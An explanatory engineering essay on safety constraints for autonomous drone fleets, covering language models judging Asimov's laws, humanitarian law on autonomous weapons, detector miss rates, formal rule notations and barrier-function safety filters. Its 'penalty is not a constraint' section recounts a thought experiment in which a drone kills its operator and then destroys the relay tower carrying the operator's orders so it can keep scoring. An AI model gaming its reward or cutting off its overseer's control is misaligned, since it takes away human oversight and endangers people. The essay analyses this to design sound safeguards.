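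Language models can now interpret the three laws as written. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, gave the laws to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked whether various instructions would violate them. The model agreed with human judges 85.1% of the time. With no rules, agreement was 83.6%, though the question was slightly different. The researchers then told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its written rules strictly. Agreement fell to 65.1% under the three laws, but was 80.9% under a much longer set of rules that the model itself had generated and amended.

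Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules hold up better because they need less moral interpretation. A rule against leaving a fenced area, for example, doesn't depend on the model's idea of goodness. That favours constraints such as "10 metres" over "no harm". The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The tests consisted of questions about scenes and text, so the results don't show how a flying machine would behave.

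In *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots*, Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) propose a separate checker between a robot's language model and its motors. The checker receives the planned commands over a one-way link but not the user's request, which makes it harder for a user to manipulate it into approving a dangerous action. If it can't verify that an action is safe, it can order a physical test or cancel the action. They write that there have been few if any efforts to implement Asimov's laws. That may be true of commercial products, but Vanderelst and Winfield's robot is a counterexample.

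Other writers would apply the First Law to people instead. In *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) see no need to teach robots the laws, but would forbid anyone to build or use a robot that violates the First Law. According to Robohub's article, the laws apply only to robots, so humans can't break them. This is a serious gap for drone fleets, because half of the eight accidents compared earlier began with a human slip.

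Ranked rules can nevertheless work if each has a narrow meaning. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its requirements, in order of priority, are "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots. They doubt that anyone can build an ethical machine, but think people can design a machine for ethical use. Auto GCAS is good evidence for that view, since its designers settled the hard questions years before any emergency.

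### Armed fleets

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to weapons that are meant to injure people. The First Law can't govern them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises the duties of the parties to a conflict: they must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The law also protects combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and it forbids "no quarter", which means refusing to spare people who give up.

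A rule that protects only one's own side can't fulfil these duties. Suppose an armed drone flies over an area with ten friendly soldiers, forty civilians and five enemy fighters, one of whom is surrendering. The ten soldiers wear beacons, and the drone may attack anyone without one. The rule protects the soldiers, but it allows the drone to target the forty civilians and the surrendering fighter, even though the law forbids this. Even if the beacons worked perfectly, they would not protect those 41 people, because none of them would have one. A rule against hitting friendly troops is still worth having, but only in addition to the legal duties.

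A person's status can also change during an attack. An aircraft flying at 15 m/s needs ten seconds to cover 150 metres, and a fighter can surrender in less time than that. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that judgement to a machine. If the weapon picks its own targets, its commander has to assess every strike it might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. It wants to restrict the types of target, the area and the duration, and to keep such weapons away from places where civilians are present.

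The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes further, proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using such weapons against people would not seriously risk breaking the law. According to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), machines are generally better at identifying vehicles and other platforms than at judging whether a human is a combatant, which supports the ICRC's position. Sorell, however, suggests in Robohub that armies with drones may lose far fewer lives overall. Even if he is right, that would not excuse an attack on someone who was surrendering.

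The proposed ban is not yet law, and the existing duties apply in the meantime. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument on such weapons but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

### An order of priority

Civil fleets also face conflicts between people, and their designers need to settle the order beforehand. This one is reasonable:

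1. Protect people before the aircraft, other property or the mission.
2. Choose the option with the lowest expected number of serious injuries, and count every person equally.
3. If the estimates are too close to separate, put the risk on people who know about it and can move away.
4. Only then try to save the aircraft.

Suppose an aircraft in the example fleet has ten seconds of battery power left and can reach only two landing spots, one near an operator and the other near a passer-by wearing headphones. Because the operator is watching the aircraft, the chance of a serious injury is 1 in 500 near the operator, compared with 1 in 100 near the passer-by. The aircraft should land near the operator. A rule that put the crew first would send it to the passer-by, where the risk is five times as high.

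If the operator is kneeling over another aircraft and facing away, the chance might be 1 in 50. The failing aircraft should then land near the passer-by, because consent doesn't oblige the operator to accept twice the risk. If both chances are about 1 in 100, under the third rule it should land near the operator.

Operators could fairly complain that this order sends the aircraft toward them because they are alert. But unlike passers-by, they know where the landing spots are and can usually stay away from them. The hourly limit in the hazard table still caps their risk.

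An aircraft with ten seconds of power left is unlikely to estimate any of these chances well. The order is more useful during planning, when the team can choose emergency landing spots that are normally empty and keep them clear.

### Finding people

All of these rules depend on the fleet detecting the person. There are four common methods:

| Method | Whom it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
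| Camera with detection software | Anyone in view | Misses people who are crouching, behind a vehicle, or in smoke or darkness |
| Radio beacon | Staff who wear one | Flat battery, blocked signal, beacon left in the van |
| Identification friend or foe (IFF) | People or vehicles with the right equipment and codes | Broken equipment or wrong codes; silence looks like a stranger |
| Area treated as always occupied | Anyone inside the boundary | Does nothing for people outside it; old maps put the boundary in the wrong place |

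A camera can detect people who aren't wearing beacons. A beacon works in the dark and can locate a wearer hidden behind a van, but the position may be off by several metres, so the safety distance has to allow for that error. Aircraft can share what they detect, but a false message from one could then cause the others to miss a person.

The fleet needs no detector for an area that it always treats as occupied. The example fleet could treat the path beside its site as always full of people and never fly over it. This wastes some airspace when the path is empty. The protected area also needs a generous boundary, because the runaway drone in Durham came down 50 metres outside the strip that the crew had cleared.

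Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query and waits for a coded answer. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but no answer could mean an enemy, a civilian or a broken radio. That ambiguity contributed to two fatal accidents involving the US Patriot air-defence missile system in the 2003 Iraq war. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado had not answered the battery's IFF query, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power.

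In April 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, bringing the number of friendly airmen killed by Patriots in the war to three. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that identification friend or foe (IFF), which was meant to recognise friendly aircraft, had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board also found that Patriot ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

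### How often a detector misses

A detector's miss rate is the share of people present whom it fails to report. Builders can lower it by having the software report a person on weaker evidence, though this also causes more false alarms. They also have to measure it in the conditions that matter, because a detector that rarely misses people walking across a lawn at noon may miss a technician crouching beside an aircraft at dusk much more often. If it finds the technician in all 150 independent trials in those conditions, the team can be about 95% confident that the miss rate there is below 2%.

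Glaser and colleagues use a technique called conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. Builders choose how often the set should contain the right label, for instance 90% of the time. If the set for an object is "person or tripod", the aircraft should keep its distance as though the object were a person. At 90%, the set would omit the right label one time in ten, which is far too often for protecting people. A stricter setting would produce larger sets, so the aircraft would also avoid more tripods.

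Suppose that the example fleet's camera system misses 2% of people and that a staff beacon fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail for the technician is

$$0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.0002 = 0.02\%.$$

The technician approaches an aircraft 60 times an hour, so both would fail about once in 83 hours of work. Something else would have to go wrong to cause an injury, such as a motor starting.

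But the failures may share a cause. A metal van can hide the technician from the camera and block the beacon's signal. If that happens on 0.5% of approaches, both systems fail at least 25 times as often as calculated. In the worst case, the camera misses the technician every time the beacon fails, so the combined failure rate is 1%, or about once in 100 minutes. Adding the beacon would then halve the camera's miss rate rather than reduce it a hundredfold, as calculated.

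None of this helps a passer-by, who has no beacon and depends on the camera's 2%. A fleet that relies on beacons therefore protects its own staff much better than passers-by, even if its written rule covers everyone. The areas treated as always occupied should compensate for this, so they should include everywhere the public can walk.

Mistaking a stranger for a member of staff, or the reverse, should not change how an aircraft flies, because the minimum distance is the same for both. The dangerous mistake is to treat a missing beacon or an unanswered query as permission to come closer. Avoiding somebody unnecessarily does little harm, as with the 15-second detour around the technician, but flying into somebody could kill them. An unidentified person must therefore count as protected, and a place that no working sensor has checked must count as occupied.

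## Writing the constraint so that a machine can check it

A drone cannot directly check the instruction "do not harm the operator" because it has no sensor for harm. Designers instead write the safety constraint as limits on things the drone can measure or estimate, such as its distance from someone, its speed and whether its motors can turn.

The US drone regulations in Part 107 contain some rules that require human judgment and others that can be tested. The pilot must ensure that the aircraft will pose no "undue hazard" to other people if it goes out of control, and only a person can judge what is undue. But a laboratory can test two of the requirements a drone must meet to fly over people under Category 3. The drone must not injure anyone as badly as a rigid object delivering 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) of energy would, and it must have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

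### Distance

The example fleet's first condition is that an aircraft must stay at least 10 metres from every person. Three numbers produce that distance:

- **Contact radius, 1 m:** a propeller could touch a person who is this close to the centre of the aircraft.
- **Error in the aircraft's position, 3 m:** the aircraft may be this far from where its computer places it.
- **Error in the person's position, 5 m:** a camera or beacon may place the person this far from where they are standing.

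They add up to 9 metres, which the designers round up to 10. The limit applies to the distance that the computer calculates. If both errors are at their largest and in the worst direction, the true distance is 8 metres shorter, so an aircraft calculated to be 10 metres away is really 2 metres away, which is close but does not touch anyone.

Simple addition is the better choice here because interference with GPS could enlarge the aircraft's error and the beacon's at the same moment. Some engineers would instead combine the errors as $\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.8$ metres, which brings the total down to about 7. That is reasonable when the errors have unrelated causes, since they are then rarely at their worst together. The designers must also know how often each error exceeds its limit. If a receiver is accurate to within 3 metres only 95% of the time, its error will exceed the limit assumed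 in the calculation one time in twenty.

### Speed

An aircraft 11 metres from the technician satisfies the distance rule even if it is flying straight at them at 15 m/s, but it can no longer stop in time. During the half-second reaction delay it covers

$$15 \times 0.5 = 7.5 \text{ metres,}$$

and braking at 5 m/s² takes a further

$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 22.5 \text{ metres.}$$

The stopping distance is therefore 30 metres. To stop 10 metres short of the technician, the aircraft needs a calculated distance of at least 40 metres when the hazard appears. If $d$ is the calculated distance in metres and $v$ is the speed towards the person in metres per second, the condition for any speed is

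$$d \ge 10 + 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

At 10 m/s the aircraft needs 25 metres, and at 5 m/s it needs 15. A slow aircraft can therefore work closer to people than a fast one.

Aviation authorities use a similar sum for the space around a whole flight area. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a planning tool based on a guide from Germany's aviation authority, adds the position errors, the distance covered during the reaction time and the braking distance. It calculates the braking distance from the aircraft's tilt angle. For the 27 degrees that the example fleet needs, the braking distance is also 22.5 metres.

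A standard formula can be wrong for a particular aircraft. In *Operational Permit*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe how they got permission to fly a tilt-wing drone over about 18,000 km² in Germany. The German guide assumed that an aircraft's thrust was twice its weight, but their drone's was only about one and a half times its weight. They argue that operators must change the formula if their aircraft needs more room than the guide assumes, and may change it if the aircraft needs less. The UK aviation regulator, the CAA, asks applicants in its guidance *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* to explain how they worked out the size of these zones.

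The 40-metre distance is also calculated for a technician who stands still. The aircraft takes 3.5 seconds to stop from top speed, and in that time someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers about 5 metres. Someone running at 5 m/s covers 17.5 metres, which is more than the 10-metre margin. The designers could add 5 metres for walking, which would raise the distance at top speed to 45 metres. To allow for running, it makes more sense to slow the aircraft near people. An aircraft flying at 5 m/s stops in 1.5 seconds, and a runner covers 7.5 metres in that time.

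### Energy, time overhead, rotors and modes

Distance and speed limits protect people only while the aircraft is under control. A limit on impact energy would still protect them after a failure, but the example fleet could not meet a 34-joule limit. Each aircraft carries about 560 joules at top speed. It would have to fly slower than 3.7 m/s to stay below 34, and a fall from 70 centimetres would be enough to reach that limit. Part 107 limits the injury rather than the aircraft's energy, so a soft airframe that crumples could comply while carrying more energy. The designers of a hard 5 kg aircraft have to keep it from flying over people.

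A rule that only keeps aircraft at least 10 metres from the technician would still allow one to hover 60 metres overhead. Outside a closed site, Part 107 forbids a Category 3 drone to "maintain sustained flight" over people who are not taking part, but it does not give a limit in seconds. Part 107 exempts participants, so the example fleet's designers must choose their own limit for the crew, such as 5 seconds in any minute.

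They also have to define "over". If an aircraft loses power at a height of 60 metres while flying at 15 m/s, it falls for about 3.5 seconds and could travel about 50 metres forward, so the people at risk are ahead of it. A useful definition counts a person as under the aircraft if they are anywhere in its fall zone, the area where it could land after losing power. An aircraft that passes at full speed then counts as over the technician for about 3.5 seconds.

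The 10-metre rule applies only while the motors have power, so that the technician can change batteries. The software should use a sensor on the disconnecting switch to check whether the power is off. If it relied on the last command it sent, it could treat a motor as unpowered when the switch had jammed and left the power on.

The last quantity is the operating mode, meaning which software or person controls the vehicle. A distance that is sensible in one mode can be dangerous in another. Part 107 allows a drone with several modes to qualify for flight over people only if the pilot cannot switch between them by accident.

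### Three notations for one rule

English is too imprecise for a computer to check, and two engineers can read the same sentence differently. Three mathematical notations help, and each suits a different part of the job. In all three versions below, $d$ is the smallest calculated distance between any person and any aircraft whose motors have power.

**A safe set** is the set of all states in which the fleet satisfies the constraint. A state is a list of everything relevant at one instant, such as each aircraft's position and speed. If $x$ is the state, the 10-metre rule is

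$$S = \{x : d(x) \ge 10\}.$$

A computer can check this many times a second by comparing two numbers. The difference $d - 10$ also measures how close the fleet is to breaking the rule, so safety filters use this form to correct commands in flight. The speed condition defines a smaller safe set, which excludes states such as being 11 metres away and moving at 15 m/s.

A safe set cannot directly express order or duration, because a state describes one instant. The rule "no more than 5 seconds over anyone in any minute", for example, depends on what happened earlier. The designers can add a timer to the state for each pair of person and aircraft, but twenty aircraft and three crew members already require 60 timers.

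**Signal temporal logic** is a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. The letter $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "at some point", and the brackets give a period in seconds from now. For an hour of flying, the rule is

$$G_{[0,3600]}\,(d \ge 10).$$

The notation can also describe what must happen after something goes wrong. If a person walks up to a hovering aircraft, the designers might require it to restore the gap within two seconds:

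$$G_{[0,3600]}\,\big(d < 10 \Rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,(d \ge 10)\big).$$

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". The example fleet could do this for someone walking. After the half-second delay, an aircraft accelerating at 5 m/s² moves 5.6 metres in the remaining second and a half, while the person covers 3 metres in the full two seconds. The second formula is weaker than the first because it allows a brief breach that the first forbids.

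Temporal logic also gives each flight a score. A flight whose closest approach is 12.5 metres passes the first formula by 2.5 metres, and one that comes within 9 metres fails by 1 metre. But during a flight, software can confirm only that the rule has held so far. The basic notation has no probabilities, so engineers cannot use it to write "no more than one collision in ten million hours". It also assumes that $d$ is correct, so a flight that broke the rule can pass if the position data is wrong.

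**An assume–guarantee contract** deals with that last problem by writing down what the rule relies on. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, define a contract as a pair $(A, G)$. $A$ lists assumptions about a component's surroundings and inputs, and $G$ lists what the component guarantees whenever those assumptions hold. (This $G$ has nothing to do with the "always" of temporal logic.) For the 10-metre rule, the contract might be:

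- **Assumptions:** the fleet has detected every person nearby. Aircraft positions are correct to 3 metres and people's positions to 5. Nobody closes the gap faster than an aircraft can back away.
- **Guarantee:** the calculated distance to every person stays at or above 10 metres, so the true distance stays at or above 2.

Contracts make it easier to divide the work. The team that builds the positioning system can guarantee an error of no more than 3 metres, and the planner's team can design around that limit. If there is an accident, investigators can check which assumption or guarantee failed.

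A component automatically meets its contract when one of the contract's assumptions is false, however badly the component behaves. If the camera misses the technician, the aircraft can fly into them without breaking the contract. Every assumption therefore needs somebody to guarantee it or a sensor to check it, and the aircraft needs a fallback action for when an assumption fails. Giacomossi and colleagues wrote contracts for a monitor that takes over when a motor, the navigation or the radio link fails. They describe the contracts as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and they have not yet tested the design on real aircraft.

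An engineer could reasonably use all three notations in one project: contracts to split the work between teams, temporal logic for anything that involves order or duration, and safe sets for in-flight checks.

### Rules for the whole group

The limit of 5 seconds over a crew member applies to each aircraft separately. If all twenty pass over the technician one after another, each is overhead for about 3.5 seconds and obeys the rule, but the technician spends about 70 seconds under an aircraft. A second limit has to apply to the fleet's total time over a crew member.

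The designers should also limit how many aircraft may be over one person at the same moment. If $N_p$ is the number of aircraft with person $p$ in their fall zones, a strict version is

$$N_p \le 1 \text{ for every person } p.$$

This matters most when a shared bug shuts down the whole fleet. The limit doesn't make that failure less likely, but only one aircraft could then fall on any one person.

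A similar rule can stop the aircraft from trapping someone in a ring. It requires all aircraft within 20 metres of a person to be on the same side of some straight line through that person. The person can then walk directly away from the line on the other side, and the distance to each of those aircraft grows with every step. Leaving a quarter of the circle open would not be enough. If two aircraft hover at the edges of the gap, each 10 metres from the person, someone walking out through the middle passes within about 7 metres of both.

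An aircraft cannot check a group rule alone, because it has to know where the others are. Even with good information, two aircraft could each see that the space over the technician is free and enter it at the same time. Each aircraft therefore has to reserve the space before entering, and one that has lost contact with the others must treat the space as taken.

Group rules also fail if members have different versions of them. In *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, Cullen, Karafili and colleagues describe an imagined swarm shared by two countries and some aid organisations during a flood. The lead drone asks two others to cross no-fly zones that protect people in nearby towns, to reach a crashed aircraft sooner. One drone's rules let it cross if the task is important enough, but the other drone belongs to the other country and needs permission from one of that country's senior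 officers.

Crossing may be the right decision, since the crew of the crashed aircraft need help. But the zone is only a strong preference for the first drone, because an important enough task outweighs it. The people in the towns get no more protection than the most permissive drone gives them. The fleet's owners should therefore agree on a minimum set of rules for protecting people before the vehicles fly together, and let each owner add stricter ones.

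### Rewriting the 80-metre rule

The same notation shows what was wrong with the 80-metre rule that, according to the book excerpt on Isegoria, governed the drone boat in the Channel Islands Harbor accident. If $d$ is now the distance from the boat to the nearest object, the rule was

$$\text{autonomy on} \Rightarrow d \ge 80.$$

Nobody has published the length of the tow line, but if it was 20 metres, the boat was 60 metres too close to the towboat when autonomy came on. No state with the line attached is in the safe set, so no command from the software could have brought the boat into compliance. The rule could work only if the boat was free to move, and it included no check for that.

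A better version controls how the boat enters autonomy mode. This is an illustration and not the maker's code. The boat may switch to autonomy only if:

1. no tow line is attached;
2. no person, boat or other object is within 80 metres;
3. a second person, who can see the boat, confirms the request within 30 seconds.

As a formula, it reads

$$\text{switch to autonomy} \Rightarrow \text{no tow line} \;\wedge\; d \ge 80 \;\wedge\; \text{confirmed},$$

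where $\wedge$ means "and". A further rule applies in every mode: if a tow line is attached, the engine stays in neutral.

On the day of the accident, either the tow line or the towboat captain's presence within 80 metres would have been enough to block the switch to autonomy. If the boat had still entered autonomy, as the book describes, the engine rule would have kept it from pulling. All of this depends on a sensor detecting the line. If the sensor fails, the system should treat the boat as under tow.

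The second act has to be independent of the first. Clicking "OK" in a box that appears after every command soon becomes a habit, and the same mistake can then pass both steps. The towboat's captain would be a good person to confirm the command, because they know whether the line is still attached and have the most to lose. The physical button installed on the boats after the accident is a simpler form of the same idea.

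The new conditions slow the work down. After casting off at 20 metres, a towboat travelling at 2.5 m/s (about 5 knots) needs 24 seconds to get 80 metres away, and the drone boat drifts meanwhile. Recovery is harder, because a boat that obeys the 80-metre rule will move away from anyone who comes to collect it. The crew must first switch autonomy off and check on the boat's display that it is off. Switching it off should therefore need only one person and no confirmation.

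The accident also involved more than one organisation. According to the excerpt, the boat ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris, and the company said the operator who made the mistake did not work for it. The software's builders may have assumed nobody would enable autonomy during a tow, while the person on the dock may have assumed the software would prevent it. A written contract would have made them settle who was responsible for keeping autonomy off during a tow.

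### Why a penalty is not a constraint

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, wrongly told a UK conference that a drone had attacked its own operator in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the Air Force denied this and that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is not evidence about any real drone, but it shows clearly how a penalty can fail.

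Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* quotes his original account. In that account, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human made the final decision on each one. When the operator refused a target, the drone lost the chance to score, so it killed the operator. After the trainers took points away for that, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

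Suppose, for example, that ten sites are worth 10 points each and the operator refuses three of them. The trainers then set a 50-point penalty for attacking the operator.

| What the drone does | Score before the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the refusals | 70 | 70 |
| Attacks the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Attacks the tower, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

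The 50-point penalty makes attacking the operator a bad choice on the short mission, but attacking the tower still raises the score. The same penalty would not protect the operator on a longer mission. With 100 sites and 30 refusals, accepting the refusals earns 700 points, while attacking the operator earns 950 after the penalty. A constraint such as "never fire at a protected party" rules out the attack whatever the score.

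That constraint would not protect the tower if nobody was in it. A second one could forbid the drone from damaging, jamming or blocking anything that carries its orders. The drone might still break contact without attacking anything, for example by flying behind a hill. To prevent this, the designers could let the drone continue its mission only while it receives a signed message from the operator, perhaps once a second. Losing the link would then end the mission, so the drone would gain nothing by cutting it.

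The most important change is to require the operator's explicit approval for every shot. In Hamilton's account, the operator was supposed to approve each target, yet the drone kept earning points after the operator was dead, which makes sense only if it could fire without approval. If the weapon stays locked until the operator approves that particular target, killing the operator or destroying the tower leaves the weapon locked.

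The designers can also keep refusals from lowering the drone's score by awarding 10 points for a refused target as well. Accepting the refusals then earns 100 points, the same as attacking the tower. But if the drone can propose its own targets, it could collect points by proposing farm machinery and waiting for the operator to refuse. A fixed list of candidate sites would prevent that. Awarding points only for approved targets also avoids the problem, but it gives the drone an incentive to mislead the operator into approving a target, perhaps with a camera angle that leaves out the house next door.

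These rules still leave gaps. A drone might forge an approval or misidentify the operator. In a swarm, one drone might block another's radio link by flying in the way. Designers can forbid each of these once they think of it, but as long as the score rewards bypassing the operator, a capable planner may find a way to do it that they missed. It is safer to remove that reward as well as forbid the acts.

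## Correcting unsafe commands in flight

Many times a second, a safety filter checks the planner's command and changes it as little as possible to keep the vehicle in the safe set. The correction doesn't depend on why the planner chose the command. If the planner steers close to the technician because doing so raises its score, the filter corrects the command just as it would if the planner had made an error.

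### The barrier function

The filter needs a number that measures how far the aircraft is from breaking the rule. Engineers call this number a control barrier function and write it as $h$. It is zero or positive in the safe set and negative everywhere else. For the example fleet's 10-metre rule,

$$h = d^2 - 10^2,$$

where $d$ is the calculated distance to a person in metres. At 20 metres $h$ is 300, at 10 metres it is zero, and at 3 metres it is −91. A person can write this function by hand, although researchers also fit barrier functions to data with neural networks.

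The filter can't wait until $h$ reaches zero, because a fast aircraft would by then be unable to stop in time. It therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

The designers choose $\gamma$, a positive constant with units of inverse seconds. When a drone is far from the person, $h$ is large and is allowed to fall quickly. The allowed rate of fall shrinks to zero as the drone approaches the limit.

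If the person stands still and the aircraft approaches at speed $v$, then $h$ changes at a rate of $-2dv$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - 100)}{2d}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the permitted approach speed at 20 metres is $0.5 \times 300 / 40 = 3.75$ m/s. If the planner commands 8 m/s, the filter cuts it to 3.75 m/s. At 12 metres the limit is 0.92 m/s. Beyond about 35 metres, the filter passes the 8 m/s command unchanged.

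Many velocities satisfy the condition, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the one nearest to the planner's choice. If $\hat{u}$ is the planner's velocity and $u$ is the corrected one, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } |u - \hat{u}|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

Suppose the planner commands a velocity of 8 m/s towards the technician and 6 m/s sideways when the aircraft is 20 metres away. The filter reduces the speed towards the technician to 3.75 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the aircraft curves around the technician. The filter calculates this correction by solving a quadratic program, which a computer can do in real time even for a team of robots, as Wang, Ames and Egerstedt found in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (2017).

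### Why the aircraft stays outside 10 metres

The proof takes one line of calculus. The quantity $h e^{\gamma t}$ changes at a rate of $e^{\gamma t}(dh/dt + \gamma h)$, which the filter's condition keeps from being negative. The quantity therefore never drops below its starting value, which means that

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

If $h$ starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so an aircraft can approach the limit but not cross it. An aircraft that starts 20 metres away will be at least 14.5 metres away after two seconds and at least 10.1 metres away after ten.

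Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, state the general theorem, which also requires $h$ to vary smoothly and the command not to jump as the state changes. For a real aircraft, the guarantee depends on several further assumptions:

- The aircraft starts in the safe set.
- Some command that it can carry out always satisfies the condition.
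- It responds to that command as the filter's model predicts.
- The filter has the correct positions and velocities, including the person's.
- The filter runs often enough that little changes between corrections.

It is easy to forget the person's velocity, but a filter that treats a walking technician as standing still will react too weakly. If the technician is 12 metres away and walking towards the aircraft at 1.5 m/s, and the gap is allowed to shrink at only 0.92 m/s, the aircraft has to back away at 0.58 m/s. If the technician keeps walking, the aircraft ends up retreating at walking pace about 7.4 metres in front of them. The calculated positions could be wrong by 8 metres in total, so there might be no actual gap between them.

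### Launching next to the operator

An aircraft switched on 3 metres from its operator is already outside the safe set, and the formula gives a permitted approach speed of −7.6 m/s. The filter therefore commands the aircraft to fly away from the operator at 7.6 m/s or more, even if the planner's command is to hover. At 1 metre, the filter would command almost 25 m/s, well above the aircraft's top speed.

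Wang and colleagues count the return to the safe set as an advantage because it corrects a robot that a disturbance has pushed over the limit. This is an advantage for a small breach in open air, but at launch the same correction makes a 5 kg aircraft move suddenly with people standing around it. If a second operator is 3 metres away on the other side, the aircraft can't satisfy the rule for both of them. The drone boat at Channel Islands Harbor may have lurched forward for a similar reason.

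The safest remedy is to keep the motors disconnected until everyone is at least 10 metres away. This adds about 13 seconds to every battery change, the time it takes to walk 10 metres away and back at 1.5 m/s.

If the site is too small for that, the designers can write a separate launch mode. The aircraft might climb straight up at no more than 1 m/s from a pad 3 metres from the operator, then switch to the 10-metre rule at a height of about 9.5 metres, where its straight-line distance from the operator is 10 metres. This needs much better position data than the ordinary rule assumes. Marking spots on the ground for the aircraft and the operator would help. The operator would still be in danger if the aircraft lost power and fell.

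The designers should also cap the speed of any retreat. Within 10 metres of a person, the filter could stop the aircraft from coming closer and make it leave at 2 m/s if its way out is clear. The cap has to be above walking pace, or somebody walking towards the aircraft could catch it. A cap is also useful in flight, when a person walks up to a hovering aircraft.

### Limited braking and late commands

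The calculations so far assume that the aircraft can change its velocity instantly. In reality, a command changes the speed gradually, and the distance responds later still. If the barrier function contains only distance, the filter can't use it to determine which acceleration to command.

Wang and colleagues solve this by including the speed in $h$. An aircraft that brakes at $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop, so it can stop before a minimum distance $D$ only if

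$$v \le \sqrt{2a(d - D)}.$$

Their barrier function is the right side minus the left, and the filter limits how fast that difference may fall, using $\gamma h^3$ in place of $\gamma h$. Another method applies the barrier condition twice. The engineer defines $h_1 = dh/dt + \kappa h$, where $\kappa$ is another chosen constant, and requires $dh_1/dt \ge -\kappa h_1$. If $h$ and $h_1$ both start nonnegative, both stay nonnegative.

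The permitted approach speeds for the example fleet differ a good deal between methods:

| Distance to a person standing still | Simple filter, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking after a 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 9.4 m/s | 15 m/s (top speed) | 15 m/s |
| 20 m | 3.75 m/s | 10 m/s | 7.8 m/s |
| 12 m | 0.92 m/s | 4.5 m/s | 2.6 m/s |

The simple filter makes the aircraft fly slower than necessary, but with this choice of $\gamma$ the aircraft can always brake hard enough to obey it. Doubling $\gamma$ to 1 would let the aircraft fly at 15 m/s until it is 33 metres from the technician. With a half-second delay it needs 30 metres to stop, so it would come to rest 3 metres away.

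The filter can allow for delay by using the position the aircraft will have reached when the command takes effect. An aircraft 20 metres away and approaching at 3.75 m/s will cover 1.9 metres during a half-second delay. The simple filter should therefore use 18.1 metres, which reduces the permitted speed to about 3.2 m/s.

### Flight tests on an F-16

A good $h$ is harder to write by hand for an aircraft with more complicated dynamics. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the aircraft a backup manoeuvre and continually simulating what would happen if the aircraft began it now. The simulation shows how close the aircraft would come to each limit before it was safe, and the smallest margin serves as $h$.

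Their filter, called Guardrails, then blends two commands without solving an optimisation problem:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_\text{pilot} + \lambda\,u_\text{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

$\lambda$ is almost zero far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The constant $\beta$ sets how early the blending starts.

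In the example fleet, the backup manoeuvre could be braking to a stop. An aircraft 50 metres from the technician at 15 m/s would stop 20 metres away, which leaves a margin of 10 metres. If $\beta$ is 0.2 per metre, the backup command gets a weight of 14%. At 42 metres, the margin is 2 metres and the weight is 67%.

The team tested Guardrails in September 2024 on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights, a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude (18,700 to 22,700 feet), position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails passed every test, and believe it was the first filter based on barrier functions to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

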